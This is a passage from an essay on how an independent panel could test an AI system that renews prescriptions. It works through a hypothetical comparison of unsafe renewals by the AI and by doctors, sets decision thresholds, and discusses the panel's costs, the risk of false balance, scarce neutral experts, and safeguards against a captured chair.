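The difference between the AI's and the doctors' rates of unsafe renewals, with its approximate standard error, is

difference = (*a* − *d*) / *n*

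standard error = √(*a* + *d*) / *n*

where *a* and *d* are the numbers of unsafe renewals that only the AI or only the doctors made, and *n* is the 2,000 requests. Suppose the panel finds 20 of the AI's 90 unsafe and 10 doubtful, and finds 28 of the doctors' 70 unsafe and 6 doubtful.

| Treatment of doubtful renewals | AI unsafe | Doctors unsafe | Difference per 1,000 requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
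| Against the AI | 30 | 28 | +1 | −6.5 to +8.5 |
| Left out | 20 | 28 | −4 | −10.8 to +2.8 |
| For the AI | 20 | 34 | −7 | −14.2 to +0.2 |

Before the test, the panel consulted patients and set the tolerable number of extra unsafe renewals at five per 1,000 requests. The AI passes if the top of the interval is below five even when every doubtful case counts against it. It fails if the bottom of the interval is above five even when every doubtful case counts in its favour. Any other result is unresolved, and doctors keep checking the AI's renewals.

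This result is unresolved because 8.5 is above 5. A panel that ignored doubtful cases would have passed the AI. If the proportions stayed the same, the AI would narrowly pass with about 7,000 requests. The panel should plan such an extension at the start, because members who can keep adding cases until they like the result will often reach the one they want.

The scores by group are also useful. Here is how many renewals a majority of each group marked unsafe.

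| Group | AI's 90 renewals | Doctors' 70 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 27 | 30 |
| Developer's nominees | 19 | 33 |
| Disinterested members | 23 | 31 |

All three groups found fewer unsafe renewals by the AI than by the doctors, though practitioners saw the smallest difference. If members couldn't tell which decisions were the AI's, practitioners weren't simply marking down a rival. They may have been stricter about the kinds of mistake AI tends to make, and their written reasons would show whether that was justified.

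The panel could still miss rare, disastrous errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 requests has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 requests, but one that occurs once in 20,000 has only about a 10% chance. So even a system that passes needs monitoring.

### Objections

If each judgement takes five minutes, a nine-member panel needs 225 hours to judge 300 renewals, or 25 hours per member. At $200 an hour, that costs $45,000. The extension would add about 400 disagreements and $60,000. This is cheap for a system that may handle millions of prescriptions, but too expensive for a tool that drafts appointment reminders. Developers replace their models every few months, but the panel's verdicts are about particular renewals, so the panel can reuse them and judge only the decisions that a new version changes. The cases have to stay secret, or a developer could train its next model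 on them.

Another worry is that giving opposed interests equal seats could create false balance, making a weak position look respectable, as when a broadcaster invites one scientist and one crank. The danger is greater under the federal rule, which balances points of view, than when a panel balances stakes. Nobody on the prescription panel has a right to have her opinion reflected in the result. If the AI repeatedly renews drugs that damage patients' kidneys, those renewals are unsafe even if the developer has three seats, and the panel would also record that the nominees' predictions had failed.

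Disinterested experts may be too scarce to fill a panel, especially in small specialties, where almost everyone who can judge the work earns a living from it or advises a company. Foreign practitioners and people in neighbouring professions can fill some seats, and testing them on cases with known answers can show whether they are competent enough. If they aren't, appointing two openly opposed groups and publishing both sets of scores is better than calling someone neutral who isn't. The panel would then produce a range of scores, which might be too wide to settle anything.

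The chair is the obvious target for anyone who wants to control the panel, because a chair who selects cases, sums up discussions and breaks ties can have more influence than three voting members. The prescription panel's chair draws cases by a method that both sides have approved, has no vote, and can't change the decision rule. An outside archive could hold the data and the members' original scores. Even so, a chair who hopes for more appointments has a reason to please whoever makes them. Having both sides choose the chair weakens that incentive, although it may favour people known for never upsetting anyone. A single fixed term would help, as would a public record of the chair's rulings, which would let either side point to a decision it considered unfair.
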